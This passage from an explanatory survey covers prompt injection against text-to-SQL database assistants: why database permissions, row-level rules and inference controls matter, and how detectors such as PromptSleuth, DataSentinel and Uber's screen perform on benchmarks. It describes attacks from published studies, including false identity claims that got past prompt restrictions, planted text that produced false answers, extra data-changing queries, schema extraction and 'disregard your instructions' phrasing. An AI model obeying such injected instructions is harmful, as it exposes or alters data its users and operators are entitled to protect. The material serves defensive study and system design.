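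The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary mixed-intent requests are undetectable. The employee's request for salaries is in plain English, and a filter needs no unusual computing power to find it. But the filter may lack information about the employee's permissions. Xiao's proof is more relevant to this case, because extra computing power can't recover information that the filter never received. The remedy is also much simpler, since the operator can give the filter access to the permissions.

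### Instructions, data and block lists

If the screen misses the second instruction, the main model may still refuse it, but an operator can't count on that. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Researchers are trying to add one by training models to prioritize instructions, marking which parts of a prompt are data, and detecting attacks. In his view, all these methods impose a distinction that the technology lacks. They can make attacks harder, but prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

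David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually correct a conventional confused deputy by changing how the program checks requests. David C argues that some of the risk will always remain with a language model, and that developers should design the system to limit the harm from a successful attack. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

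The same post warns against block lists, which reject text containing known attack phrases. An attacker can reword the same instruction in unlimited ways, so a list can't cover them all. Block lists can also miss mixed-intent requests because the unauthorised part may not have contained an attack phrase in the first place. A company could block the word "salary", but that would also block the payroll manager and every employee asking about their own pay.

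Even a reliable boundary between instructions and data would not solve mixed-intent requests. It would help against indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's instruction is in the data. But the sales question and the salary question both come from the user, and both are genuine instructions. The system would still have to check whether this user is allowed to see the salaries.

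## Why do database permissions not close the gap on their own?

A database checks permissions on every query, without relying on the language model. If each query ran under the employee's own login, the database in the earlier example would withhold the three salaries however the employee worded the message. But many assistants use one login for everyone, so the database applies the application's permissions instead of the employee's. Even careful configuration leaves some gaps, because permissions don't control what a person can work out from the answers to permitted queries.

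### What the database checks

Administrators usually grant permissions to roles, such as "sales analyst", and assign logins to those roles. A basic permission names a table and an operation. In SQL, SELECT reads records, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. The database runs a query only if the login that sent it has every permission the query needs.

Many databases can also restrict individual columns. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* built such rules in PostgreSQL, an open-source database, so that a role could, for example, read a table of students but not their email addresses.

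Suppose a role may read the sales table and do nothing else. A query that adds up last month's sales succeeds. A query that deletes a sale fails because the role may not delete data, and one that reads salaries fails because the role may not read that table. Fei and colleagues note that MySQL returns an error when a query isn't permitted, while Snowflake can hide the protected values and return the rest.

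The database receives the SQL and the login but not the user's message, so the legitimate sales question in a mixed-intent request does not help the salary question pass. If the assistant writes a separate query for each question, the database checks both queries. If it combines them, the combined query needs both permissions.

### One account for every user

An application account loses this advantage because it needs every permission that any of its users needs. If the payroll manager looks up salaries through the assistant, the account must be able to read the salary table. When the sales employee asks for the same salaries, the query arrives under the same login, so the database runs it.

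The account's permissions must include every permission the company wants any user to have, so each user can potentially reach everything those permissions allow. Giving the assistant to one more person with broad duties can therefore widen everyone else's access.

Shared accounts are less risky in conventional web applications because programmers write the queries in advance. For example, a page that shows an employee's payslip runs a fixed query containing the logged-in employee's ID. The account can read every payslip, but a correctly written program never requests someone else's. A database assistant lacks this safeguard because the model writes a new query for each message.

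*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the language model in such systems usually carries the user's influence to a component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the underlying weakness itself. An outside visitor with no direct access to a database can then reach it through the chatbot's connection.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older case of the same problem at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to the directory where it stored statistics about its own use.

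That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place to save the debugging information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The operating system had applied its rules correctly. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It should have used its own authority to save the statistics and the user's authority to save the debugging information, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. A database assistant with an application account makes the same mistake when it uses the application's authority to fetch data for a user who lacks permission to see it.

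Hardy considered making the compiler reject certain file names. But some users had good reasons to write to the directory, and the programmers would have had to update the list of rejected names whenever they added a sensitive file. He preferred a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the debugging file, and so couldn't direct the compiler to a file the user wasn't allowed to access.

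David C cites a similar principle for language models, from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For a database assistant, this means running each query with the permissions of the user who asked the question.

### A laboratory test of seven attacks

Before testing the five open-source assistants described earlier, Pedro's team studied the problem on its own website. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) describes the site, a simple job board with a chatbot and two database tables, one for users and one for job postings. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and the LangChain framework. Its database login had permission to read every table and run any kind of statement, so the model was the only safeguard.

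The team built a "chain" version of the chatbot, which ran one query per question, and an "agent" version, which could run several. They tried seven kinds of attack, repeating each 30 times on every version that could support it.

Three attacks against LangChain's standard prompt, which contained no security restrictions, worked every time. They let a user delete a table, change someone else's record or obtain the full contents of the user table.

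For two further attacks, the team added restrictions to the prompt. In one, they told the model to read data but never change it. In the other, they gave the model the current user's ID and told it to return only that user's data. Both restrictions stopped simple attempts. For example, when user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query with contradictory conditions, so it returned nothing.

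But other wording got past both restrictions in all 30 attempts. A false claim about the user's identity was enough to get past the restriction on reading. The correct ID and the false claim were both text in the prompt, and the model had to choose between them.

The last two were the planted-text attacks described earlier. The false answer worked every time on the chain version and 60% of the time on the agent version. The extra query, which changed a user's record, worked every time on the agent version, the only one that could run it.

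The 30 repetitions show that certain prompts worked consistently, but they don't show that most attack prompts would work. The team had also set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so the repetitions were not 30 independent tests. The later conference version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), reports the same success rates from 20 repetitions.

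Results also varied between models. The attack with an extra query failed on GPT-4 according to the 2023 version, but succeeded according to the 2025 version. All the models are now old, but the team's broader warning depends less on them. The researchers knew of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every possible input.

### What a read-only account stopped

The 2023 study also tested restrictions enforced by the database. For this, Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an existing online bookshop application, which they filled with data on about 212,000 books and two million reviews. Without defences, all seven attacks worked in this application too.

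The team then gave the chatbot its own read-only login, while the rest of the website kept a login with full access. This barely affected speed and stopped four of the seven attacks.

| Effect of the attack | Operation that causes the harm | Stopped by the read-only account? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Deleting | Yes |
| Change records | Changing | Yes |
| Obtain a whole table | Reading | No |
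| Get past a ban on changes in the prompt | Deleting | Yes |
| Get past a ban on reading other users' data in the prompt | Reading | No |
| Give another user a false answer | None (the query is harmless) | No |
| Run an extra query that changes data | Changing | Yes |

These results occur because a read-only permission blocks every query that changes data and allows every query that reads from a table the login may use. A newer model might write harmful queries less often, but the database applies the same rule to a query whichever model wrote it.

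The 2025 version further supports this explanation. Pedro and colleagues left database permissions out of their set of LangChain tools because administrators have to configure permissions in the database. They used a read-only query filter instead, and it stopped the same four attacks because, like permissions, it sorts queries by operation.

Stricter table permissions could stop some of the others. If the chatbot doesn't need the user table, an administrator can remove its access to that table so that nobody can obtain it through the chatbot. The 2025 version recommends keeping sensitive information in separate tables or databases that the model can't reach.

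Table and column permissions don't help when users need only some of the records in a table. Suppose each user may ask for their own email address. A query for the user's own address and a query for someone else's read the same columns of the same table. They need the same permissions, so the database must allow both or block both.

Database permissions also don't prevent false answers, because the query is harmless and the database correctly returns postings that the user is allowed to read.

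### The case for permissions

None of this justifies replacing database permissions with a model's judgement, which can be unreliable. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* found that in one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini refused only 71% of those it should have refused, even with the user's permissions in its prompt. Having a model also check the finished query against the permissions raised this to 86%. The correct decisions came from an ordinary program that compared tables and columns with the policy.

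Longer and more complex policies made all the tested systems less reliable. Fei and colleagues also found that some models correctly followed the access rules in their written reasoning but then produced a query that broke them.

A database that checks permissions doesn't make this kind of mistake, and it applies the same permissions however a request is worded. Fei and colleagues therefore want enforcement to stay in the database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of database assistants, recommends read-only access, among other protections. Pedro and colleagues (2026) conclude that even models trained to resist malicious prompts still need privilege limits outside the model.

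*Role-Conditioned Refusals* criticises developers who assume that the database will catch every bad query after the model has written it. The paper objects to relying on permissions alone or configuring them badly. In the job-board test, PostgreSQL's permission system didn't fail; the researchers had deliberately given the chatbot unrestricted access.

### Rules for individual rows

A row-level rule can separate the two email queries. It attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies that condition to every query. For example, the rule might allow access only to rows whose user ID matches that of the person asking. If user 5 asks for everyone's email address, the database returns only user 5's.

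Pedro and colleagues tested the same restriction by rewriting queries before they reached the database. The rewriting stopped the attack that retrieved a whole table and the one that read another user's data. PostgreSQL and several other databases can enforce such rules themselves.

For this to work, the database must be able to identify the real user. The company can give each person a database login, or the application can keep a shared login and pass the user's identity to the database. Either way, the identity must come from the system that logged the user in, never from the conversation. The application must also prevent the model's queries from changing it. In the job-board test, the ID was in the prompt, so the model could accept a false claim in its place.

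In the salary example, a row-level rule could let employees see only their own pay and the payroll manager see everyone's. The employee who sent the mixed-intent request would then get the sales figures but not the colleagues' salaries, even if nobody detected the second instruction.

Row-level rules can also produce misleading answers. If the employee asks for the company's average salary, the database averages the only row the employee can see and returns the employee's own salary, which the model may then report as the company average. Fei and colleagues warn that silently hiding data can create this kind of mismatch between a user's question and the result.

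The company may want the employee to know the true average. But to calculate it, a query must read every salary, and a login that can read every salary can also list them. The company could give employees access only to totals and averages, but they can sometimes infer individual salaries from those figures.

### The schema can still leak

Row-level rules protect records but not the schema. Because the prompt usually contains the schema, a user may be able to get it from the model without running a query. According to the 2025 study by Pedro and colleagues, neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex, a similar framework, had measures to prevent this. The study describes learning the schema as an attacker's first step towards producing a particular query.

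Fei and colleagues describe a simple way to reduce the exposure by limiting the schema in the prompt to the parts that the user's role may access. This requires the software to know the role when it builds the prompt. A model that can query the database may still obtain more of the schema. PostgreSQL, for example, normally lets any login read its list of tables and columns. Row-level rules alone would probably not have stopped the Synack tester, who obtained a table's structure.

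### Two permitted totals and one salary

Users can also deduce protected data from permitted answers. Fei and colleagues describe a user who can't read the salary column but can read hourly wages and hours worked, and can multiply the two to estimate someone's pay. Their benchmark leaves out such cases because ordinary role permissions can't describe them.

Researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning (1979) distinguish access controls, which limit the data a user may read or change, from inference controls, which limit what a user can deduce from a series of answers.

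In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) give a worked example using an invented university department with 12 people. The database answers questions about groups but not individuals. A user knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor and wants to find out her salary.

The database refuses any question about a group of fewer than two people, so the user can't ask for the total salary of female computer science professors. It does answer these two questions:

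- The total salary of all five women is $90,000.
- The total salary of the four women who aren't computer science professors is $75,000.

The difference is $15,000, which must be Dodd's salary. Both groups meet the minimum size, and neither answer reveals an individual salary by itself.

The database also rejects queries about more than ten people. Otherwise, the user could subtract the total for everyone except Dodd ($179,000) from the total for the whole department ($194,000) and get the same result.

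Raising the minimum group size doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose a database covers *n* people and refuses questions about groups smaller than *k* or larger than *n* − *k*. Denning and colleagues define a "general tracker" as any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. A user can then find the total for any group *C* that is too small to ask about directly:

total(*C*) = total(*C* or *T*) + total(*C* or not *T*) − total(everyone)

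The first two totals on the right together count everyone once and the members of *C* a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. The user can get the total for everyone by adding the totals for *T* and not *T*, and so only has to ask about groups the database accepts.

In the example, the seven men can serve as *T*. The total for Dodd and the men is $119,000, and the total for Dodd and the women is $90,000, since Dodd is one of the women. Adding these two totals and subtracting $194,000 again gives $15,000. The same *T* works for anyone the user can identify by a combination of characteristics.

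A general tracker can't exist if *k* is more than a quarter of *n*. In a company of 1,000 people, the database would then have to refuse questions about any group of 250 or fewer. Other methods could still reveal individual data, and Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size would make the database useless for statistics without securing its records.

Permissions can't prevent this because the database checks each query separately. *Secure Databases* (1979) notes that even sophisticated access controls of the time had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Checking each part of a message separately doesn't help either. Each total is authorised, so a message asking for both contains no forbidden instruction for a screen to find.

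*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, by Denning and Schlorer, discusses adding random changes, or "noise", to the data as one countermeasure. Small errors may be acceptable in population statistics, but a shop manager who asks for today's sales wants the exact figure.

### Checking a question against earlier answers

In *SafeNLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried training the model to consider earlier answers. In one of their examples, a school forbids users from seeing students' names together with their disability status. A user asks for the names of all students in a class, and then for the names of those with no recorded disability. Anyone who appears only in the first list has a recorded disability.

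The school could stop this by blocking all access to the disability column. But then staff who use the same role couldn't count how many students need support. The rule concerns a combination of facts, each of which may be acceptable alone.

*SafeNLIDB* gives the model the schema, the school's rules in plain language, the earlier questions and their queries, and the new question. The rules can protect a column, certain rows or a combination of the two. The model first judges whether the new answer, together with the earlier ones, would reveal protected data. If so, the system refuses. Otherwise, it runs the model's query.

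To train the system, the team used a larger model to generate harmful and harmless conversations based on nine attack patterns. They then trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to reason about safety and write correct SQL. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether an interaction was safe. The last column covers only attacks that infer protected data from aggregate figures, the kind closest to the Dodd example.

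| Model | Team's own benchmark | Outside benchmark | Inference from aggregates (own benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 52.4% | 54.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 84.6% | 64.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 69.1% | 52.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 81.9% | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o without this training | 79.1% | 60.2% | 50.0% |

The training helped both models, but the outside benchmark is the harder test of whether they learned a general skill, because the team built its own benchmark with the same process that produced the training data. The trained models were wrong more than a third of the time on the outside benchmark, and the trained Qwen model missed most of the aggregate attacks even on the team's own.

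On the team's benchmark, the trained Llama model also wrongly judged about 16% of harmless interactions to be unsafe, and the trained Qwen model about 10%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how well the best current models would do.

*SafeNLIDB* addresses a kind of leak that ordinary permissions can't describe, but its decisions are estimates. An operator can combine such a check with permissions tied to the real user, so that if the model wrongly approves a question, the query can still read only the data those permissions allow.

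## How well do detectors find a malicious task placed beside a legitimate one?

Few studies have tested detectors on messages that combine a legitimate task with a malicious one, and their results differ widely. In *PromptSleuth*, the best of eight existing defences missed 35% of malicious inputs in the hardest test and flagged 12% of harmless ones. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer screen built at Uber blocked 92% of the mixed messages in its test. In both studies, the team that proposed a detector also wrote the test. Neither test includes a request that is allowed for one user but not another, so neither covers the salary question.

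### Three tiers of difficulty

*PromptSleuth* presents both a detector and a benchmark, a standard set of test inputs. The benchmark has three tiers:

- **Easy.** Each prompt contains one task, and the attacks use techniques from earlier benchmarks, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions.
- **Medium.** Each prompt still contains one task, but the attacks also use newer techniques, such as disguising an instruction as data or putting emotional pressure on the model.
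- **Hard.** Legitimate and injected tasks alternate within one prompt. For example, a translation request may also contain an order that claims to come from the operator.

The hard tier comes closest to a mixed-intent request, but unlike the salary question, its injected tasks still rely on tricks such as false authority.

The tiers also differ in where their prompts come from, not just in the number of tasks. The team based the single-task prompts on an earlier benchmark published with a detector called DataSentinel. It based the hard tier on AgentDojo, a public set of tests for AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software. A detector might therefore do worse on the hard tier because the tasks are different, not only because they are bundled. To isolate the effect of bundling, a test would have to add legitimate tasks to the same attacks and change nothing else.

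### How eight existing defences performed

Four of the eight defences are prompt templates, which change the text around the user's input. They add a warning, repeat the original instruction or mark where the input begins and ends.

Known-answer detection instructs a model to repeat a secret key while it processes the input. If the key is missing from the reply, an injected instruction has probably diverted the model. DataSentinel uses a model fine-tuned for this check. SecAlign trains the main model to resist injected instructions, and PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose language model to look for them.

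In the table, the first figure in each pair is the false positive rate and the second is the false negative rate.

| Defence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt templates | 0% / – | 100% / 88–99% | 83–90% / 31–38% |
| Known-answer detection | – | 0% / 100% | – |
| SecAlign | – | 50% / 60% | 60% / 70% |
| DataSentinel | 0% / 0% | 40% / 55% | 100% / 28% |
| PromptArmor | 0.7% / 3.7% | – / 12% | 12% / 35% |

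DataSentinel made no errors on the easy tier, which resembles its own benchmark. On the hard tier, it flagged every harmless input and still missed 28% of the malicious ones. Its false negative rate was lower on the hard tier than on the medium tier only because it flagged far more inputs overall.

If a rule flags inputs at random, its two error rates add up to about 100%, whatever proportion it flags. On the hard tier, PromptArmor's add up to 47%, but DataSentinel's add up to 128%, SecAlign's to 130% and each template's to at least 114%. DataSentinel, SecAlign and the templates therefore did worse than guessing, which suggests that something about the harmless prompts triggered them more than the attacks did.

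An outside test supports part of this result. In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that DataSentinel flagged 37% to 40% of harmless messages to a recipe assistant. They attribute this to DataSentinel treating ordinary user instructions as attacks. An instruction in a retrieved document may signal an attack, but nearly every message to an assistant contains instructions.

### What these error rates mean in use

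Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and PromptArmor performs as it did on the hard tier. It catches 65 of the malicious requests and misses 35. It also flags about 12,000 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only about one in 185 flagged requests is malicious.

If the operator blocks every flagged message, about 12,000 people with legitimate requests get no answer. If staff instead spend one minute reviewing each flagged message, the work takes about 200 hours, and 35 attacks still go undetected.

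At its easy-tier error rates, PromptArmor would catch 96 attacks and flag about 670 harmless requests, so one alarm in eight would be a real attack. An operator who relied on the easy test would greatly underestimate the number of false alarms.

The detector's false positive rate would have to be about 0.065% for half its alarms to be real while it still caught 65 attacks. The share of malicious requests in this example is invented, and real harmless messages may be simpler than those in the hard tier.

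### How PromptSleuth compares tasks

The team's own detector, also called PromptSleuth, judges what a message asks for and tries to disregard how it is worded. It works in three steps:

1. A language model summarises the tasks in the operator's instructions and in the user's message, using two to five words for each.
2. The model compares each of the user's tasks with the operator's tasks and labels each pair as related or unrelated.
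3. The detector groups the related tasks together. If any of the user's tasks is left over, it flags the whole message.

An API token is a secret code that gives a program access to a service. The detector would flag a message that asked an email assistant to both "send email" and "send API token", because only the first is related to the assistant's purpose.

This method considers each task separately, so a legitimate task can't dilute a malicious one. It also compares short summaries, so it depends less on the wording of known attacks. But like any method that judges each part, it has more chances to raise a false alarm on a long message.

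*PromptSleuth* gives two versions of the final rule. In the instructions to the model, any unrelated pair of tasks is enough to flag a message, while the formal algorithm flags a task only if it is unrelated to all the others. If an assistant has several purposes, such as handling email and calendars, the first rule could flag an ordinary request to send an email because it has nothing to do with calendars.

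### PromptSleuth's results and delay

The team tested PromptSleuth with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and compared it with three of the earlier defences. The table again gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate.

| Detector | DataSentinel's benchmark | PromptSleuth's benchmark | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0% / 0% | 5.0% / 66.7% | 0.01% / 48.8% |
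| SecAlign | 0% / 59.7% | 45.5% / 49.5% | 38.6% / 86.6% |
| PromptArmor | 0.7% / 3.7% | 9.3% / 8.3% | 3.6% / 11.7% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 0% / 0% | 14.5% / 0.09% | 2.9% / 5.3% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 0% / 0% | 0.08% / 0.07% | 2.4% / 3.4% |

PromptSleuth missed almost no attacks on its own benchmark. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, it flagged more harmless inputs than PromptArmor, because the model sometimes mistook text inside the user's data for a separate task. Using GPT-5-mini, which summarised the tasks more reliably, almost eliminated these false alarms.

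DataSentinel missed 67% of malicious inputs across the whole benchmark but no more than 55% in any tier, which is impossible if both sets of figures come from the same data and settings. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact figures deserve caution. It also doesn't break down PromptSleuth's own results by tier, so it's unclear how well that detector handles bundled tasks in particular.

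AgentDojo is a better test because other researchers wrote it, although the PromptSleuth team based the hard tier on it. At the error rates PromptSleuth had on AgentDojo when running on GPT-5-mini, it would catch about 97 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example and flag about 2,400 harmless requests, so one alarm in 26 would be real.

The more accurate version, which uses GPT-5-mini, took 13.6 seconds per check on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for a very short question to the same model without detection. With GPT-4.1-mini, a check took 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the short question. The team recommends GPT-4.1-mini as the best balance of speed, cost and accuracy, though that version flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs on the team's own benchmark.

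Using an even smaller model or asking for more explanation didn't help. In a trial with 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-nano missed 44% of the attacks. Requiring GPT-4.1-mini to explain its reasoning raised its false negative rate from 0% to about 15% and nearly doubled the delay. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster or summarise tasks better.

### A related task can still be forbidden

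PromptSleuth checks whether a task is related to the application's purpose, but a related task can still be forbidden to a particular user. If the operator describes a database assistant's purpose as answering questions about company data, the sales question and the salary question are both related to it, so the mixed-intent request passes.

The operator could narrow the purpose to sales reporting. PromptSleuth would then flag the salary question, but it would also flag the same question from the payroll manager, because it doesn't receive the user's permissions.

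*PromptSleuth* acknowledges a similar limit with an example from AgentDojo. Booking the cheapest hotel and booking the most expensive one are nearly the same task, but in the test the user wants one and the other is an attack. The paper suggests that operators define more precisely what the application may do. That would help with rules that apply to everyone, such as a price limit, but not with rules that depend on who is asking.

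PromptSleuth can also flag messages that are merely off topic. If an employee asks a sales assistant for last month's figures and the time zone of Denver, the method treats the message as an attack because the second task is unrelated to sales.

Comparing tasks is still useful when the second task falls outside the application's purpose. It might have caught the Synack tester's message, for example, because describing a database table is not part of answering questions about projects.

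### Checking messages against a list of permitted tasks

Uber's screen applies a similar idea in more detail, using a written list of the tasks an assistant may perform instead of a summary of the operator's instructions. A language model receives the list and the message and either allows or blocks the message. The same model checks the assistant's reply before the user sees it.

Pal and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four imaginary assistants, which handle office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. They made 180 of these messages by attaching an off-topic or malicious instruction to a valid request, such as a booking request followed by an order to send data to an outsider. These are very close to mixed-intent requests, although the set includes assistants' replies as well as users' messages.

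The screen blocked 92.2% of the mixed messages, or 166 of 180, and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the harmless messages. In the example with 100,000 requests, it would catch about 92 attacks and flag about 3,600 harmless requests, so about one in 40 flagged requests would be an attack. Uber reports a false positive rate below 1% in live use.

Pal and colleagues also asked whether a mixed message should count as permitted, since part of it is legitimate. If it does, the screen's false positive rate rises from 3.6% to 17.1%, even though its decisions stay the same. An operator who wants to answer the permitted part of each message would therefore count far more false positives than one who wants to refuse the whole message.

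The benchmark also compares different ways of describing an assistant's limits. The following results exclude the mixed messages.

| What the screen received | Malicious messages blocked | Off-topic messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted tasks | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined list of permitted tasks | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
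| List of forbidden tasks | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Permitted and forbidden tasks | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The general description was enough to catch most open attacks. The list of permitted tasks helped most with ordinary-sounding requests that belonged to another assistant, such as a banking request sent to the travel assistant. A list of forbidden tasks missed most of these because nobody can list everything an assistant shouldn't do.

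The test favours the screen in several ways. Pal and colleagues labelled the messages using the same list of permitted tasks that they gave the screen, and they refined that list after studying the screen's errors on the benchmark. The refinement is less of a concern because results were similar on parts of the benchmark that they hadn't used for it. They also generated most of the attacks from templates and didn't run any other detector on the mixed messages. The 92.2% result therefore shows that a screen can catch many such messages, but not that this screen is better than PromptSleuth or PromptArmor at doing so.

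Uber's screen is much faster than PromptSleuth because it runs on the company's own hardware and outputs only one token. Half of its checks finished within about 25 milliseconds.

The list still belongs to the assistant, not the user. The benchmark includes attempts to read another person's mailbox. The screen can recognise these if the message makes clear whose mailbox it is, but it can't look up whether an account belongs to the sender.

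### Other detectors tested on users' messages

Other work from 2026 tests detectors on what users type, but not on a legitimate task joined to a separate malicious one.

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) used general-purpose language models to judge messages to public-service chatbots in Singapore. The model must set aside any fictional or academic framing, identify the core request and assess its potential harm. It then criticises its first decision before giving a final verdict.

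The test used 770 harmless messages from real traffic and 159 automatically generated attacks. The model now in use, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, missed 13% of the attacks. Its published precision (the share of flagged messages that were attacks) implies that it flagged about 4% of the harmless messages. GPT-5.1 missed 21% of the attacks but flagged only about three of the 770 harmless messages. Meta's much smaller Prompt Guard missed 84% of the attacks.

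These results suggest that a capable language model is a better judge of disguised requests than a small classifier, but adds a delay of 1.4 to 5.9 seconds. Adding more judges helped little. The best pair did slightly better than the best single model, but every combination of four did worse than the best three of its members.

Some attacks in the test hid a harmful request inside a story or a piece of code, but Le and colleagues had no separate category for bundled tasks. The judge checks for harmful information and attempts to get around safety rules, so it would be unlikely to flag the salary question.

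Wang and colleagues instead examined the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a message. They gave the model 30 permitted and 30 forbidden questions and calculated the average difference between the two sets of activations. Their detector measures how strongly a new message's activations show that difference. It missed fewer than 1% of attacks on the recipe assistant and flagged 0.3% to 2.7% of harmless messages.

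Another test used a simulated factory monitor, which resembles a database assistant and is allowed to read data but not change it. The detector caught every attack and flagged 3.7% of harmless messages. Prompt Guard 2 missed between 0% and 91% of the same attacks, depending on the technique.

Each of these attacks disguised a single forbidden request and included no legitimate task. The team also kept only harmless questions that the assistant had accepted and forbidden questions that it had refused before they added the attack. This removed cases that were difficult for the model, so the detector may do worse in ordinary use. Since the monitor's rule separates reading data from changing it, the test doesn't cover users who are allowed to read only some of the data.

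In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which users' messages join an ordinary request to a condition that either supports or contradicts the operator's instructions. Their detector examines the main model's attention, a measure of how strongly each word in the message is connected to each word in the operator's instructions. It uses these measurements to classify messages as contradicting the instructions, supporting them or doing neither.

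Treating supporting and contradictory instructions as separate classes made the detector better at finding contradictions, because the two can use similar words. Jia and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed earlier detectors. But the part added to each message is a condition on how to behave, not necessarily a separate task. The detector also needs an instruction to compare the added part with. A request for salaries doesn't contradict the operator's instructions if they don't mention salaries.

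Several guard models (separate models that classify content as safe or unsafe) did poorly on compound requests in an outside test. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful tasks into steps that looked harmless individually, then joined the steps into one input. Even with every step visible, the best guard model, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 27% of the tasks. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%. The largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest but performed about the same, so *AgentHazard* attributes the weakness to training data rather than model size.

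*AgentHazard* tested guard models made by others, so its test is more independent than the two benchmarks of mixed messages. But it doesn't directly test mixed-intent requests, because the harm comes from the combination of steps rather than a single unauthorised instruction.

### Detectors tested on text from outside

Much of the remaining work is on detecting indirect prompt injection. Some of the detectors are very accurate, but their results don't carry over easily to users' messages.

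*BASIS* (2026) uses the main model's attention to detect injected instructions and reports an AUC of 1 on four language tasks, including summarisation and reading comprehension. Prompt Guard's AUC was 0.77 on one of those tasks, classifying text as positive or negative. Finding an instruction is strong evidence of an attack in text the model is only supposed to process, but not in a user's message.

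On AgentDojo, the context-aware detector from Liu and colleagues reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 60% to 0%. Attacks that a program had adapted to the defence succeeded 8% of the time. The detector removes whole sentences, so if an attacker puts an instruction in a sentence that the task needs, removing the instruction also removes what the task needs. The legitimate and malicious questions in a mixed-intent request can also share a sentence.

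A model can recognise an attack and still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 15 models on web pages containing injected instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. This supports running detection as a separate step instead of relying on the main model to refuse. However, strong detectors in the study also rejected many harmless pages.

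*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) found that detectors can also differ in which attacks they catch. The study compared five methods that read a model's internal signals, using 2,000 attacks in outside data for each of two open models. It then separated the attacks the model had followed from those it had not.

PIShield, a detector trained to recognise whether an injection is present, was better at finding failed attacks than successful ones. On the Qwen model, its AUC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention has moved away from its original task, was better at finding successful attacks, with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for failed ones. Both detectors showed the same pattern on the second model, Gemma.

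Gupta and Tembey suggest that obvious attacks are easy to detect and refuse, while subtle ones can influence the answer without being recognised. A detector's overall score can therefore hide poor performance on the attacks that do damage. PIShield scored high on failed attacks, so its clearest warnings would be about instructions that the model was going to ignore anyway.

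## How well do screens built for database assistants work?

Two teams have published screens made for database assistants, and both report catching almost every attack in their tests. Most of these attacks contained SQL code, or tried to change data or learn technical details about the database. Neither screen receives the user's identity, so neither can distinguish the sales employee's request for salaries from the payroll manager's. Both teams check the user's message and the query the model writes, and in both studies the query check caught attacks that the message check missed.

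### What counted as a malicious question

In *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems*, Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025) built SQLShield, a dataset of more than 10,500 questions. Each question comes with an SQL query and a label, malicious or safe. They counted a question as malicious if its query would expose sensitive information, alter or destroy data, or overload the database.

The roughly 5,100 safe questions are a random selection from WikiSQL and Spider, two public collections of questions with matching queries. The team created about 5,400 malicious ones:

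- About 3,000 are ordinary questions in which the team replaced a value, such as the name of a city, with a fragment of SQL.
- About 1,000 are SQL commands entered in place of a question.
- About 1,000 are plain-language requests to change data or reveal technical information, such as the database's version.
- About 400 tell the model to disregard its rules and run a forbidden command.

The largest group of messages resembles mixed-intent requests, because each message contains most of a legitimate question. But the malicious part is code, which is much easier to spot than a second question in plain English.

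In this dataset, "sensitive information" mainly means facts about the database itself, such as its name, structure and current login. The paper's example of a safe question asks for the salaries of all employees living in London. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would therefore let the salary question in the mixed-intent example through.

### Two classifiers and a 70% improvement

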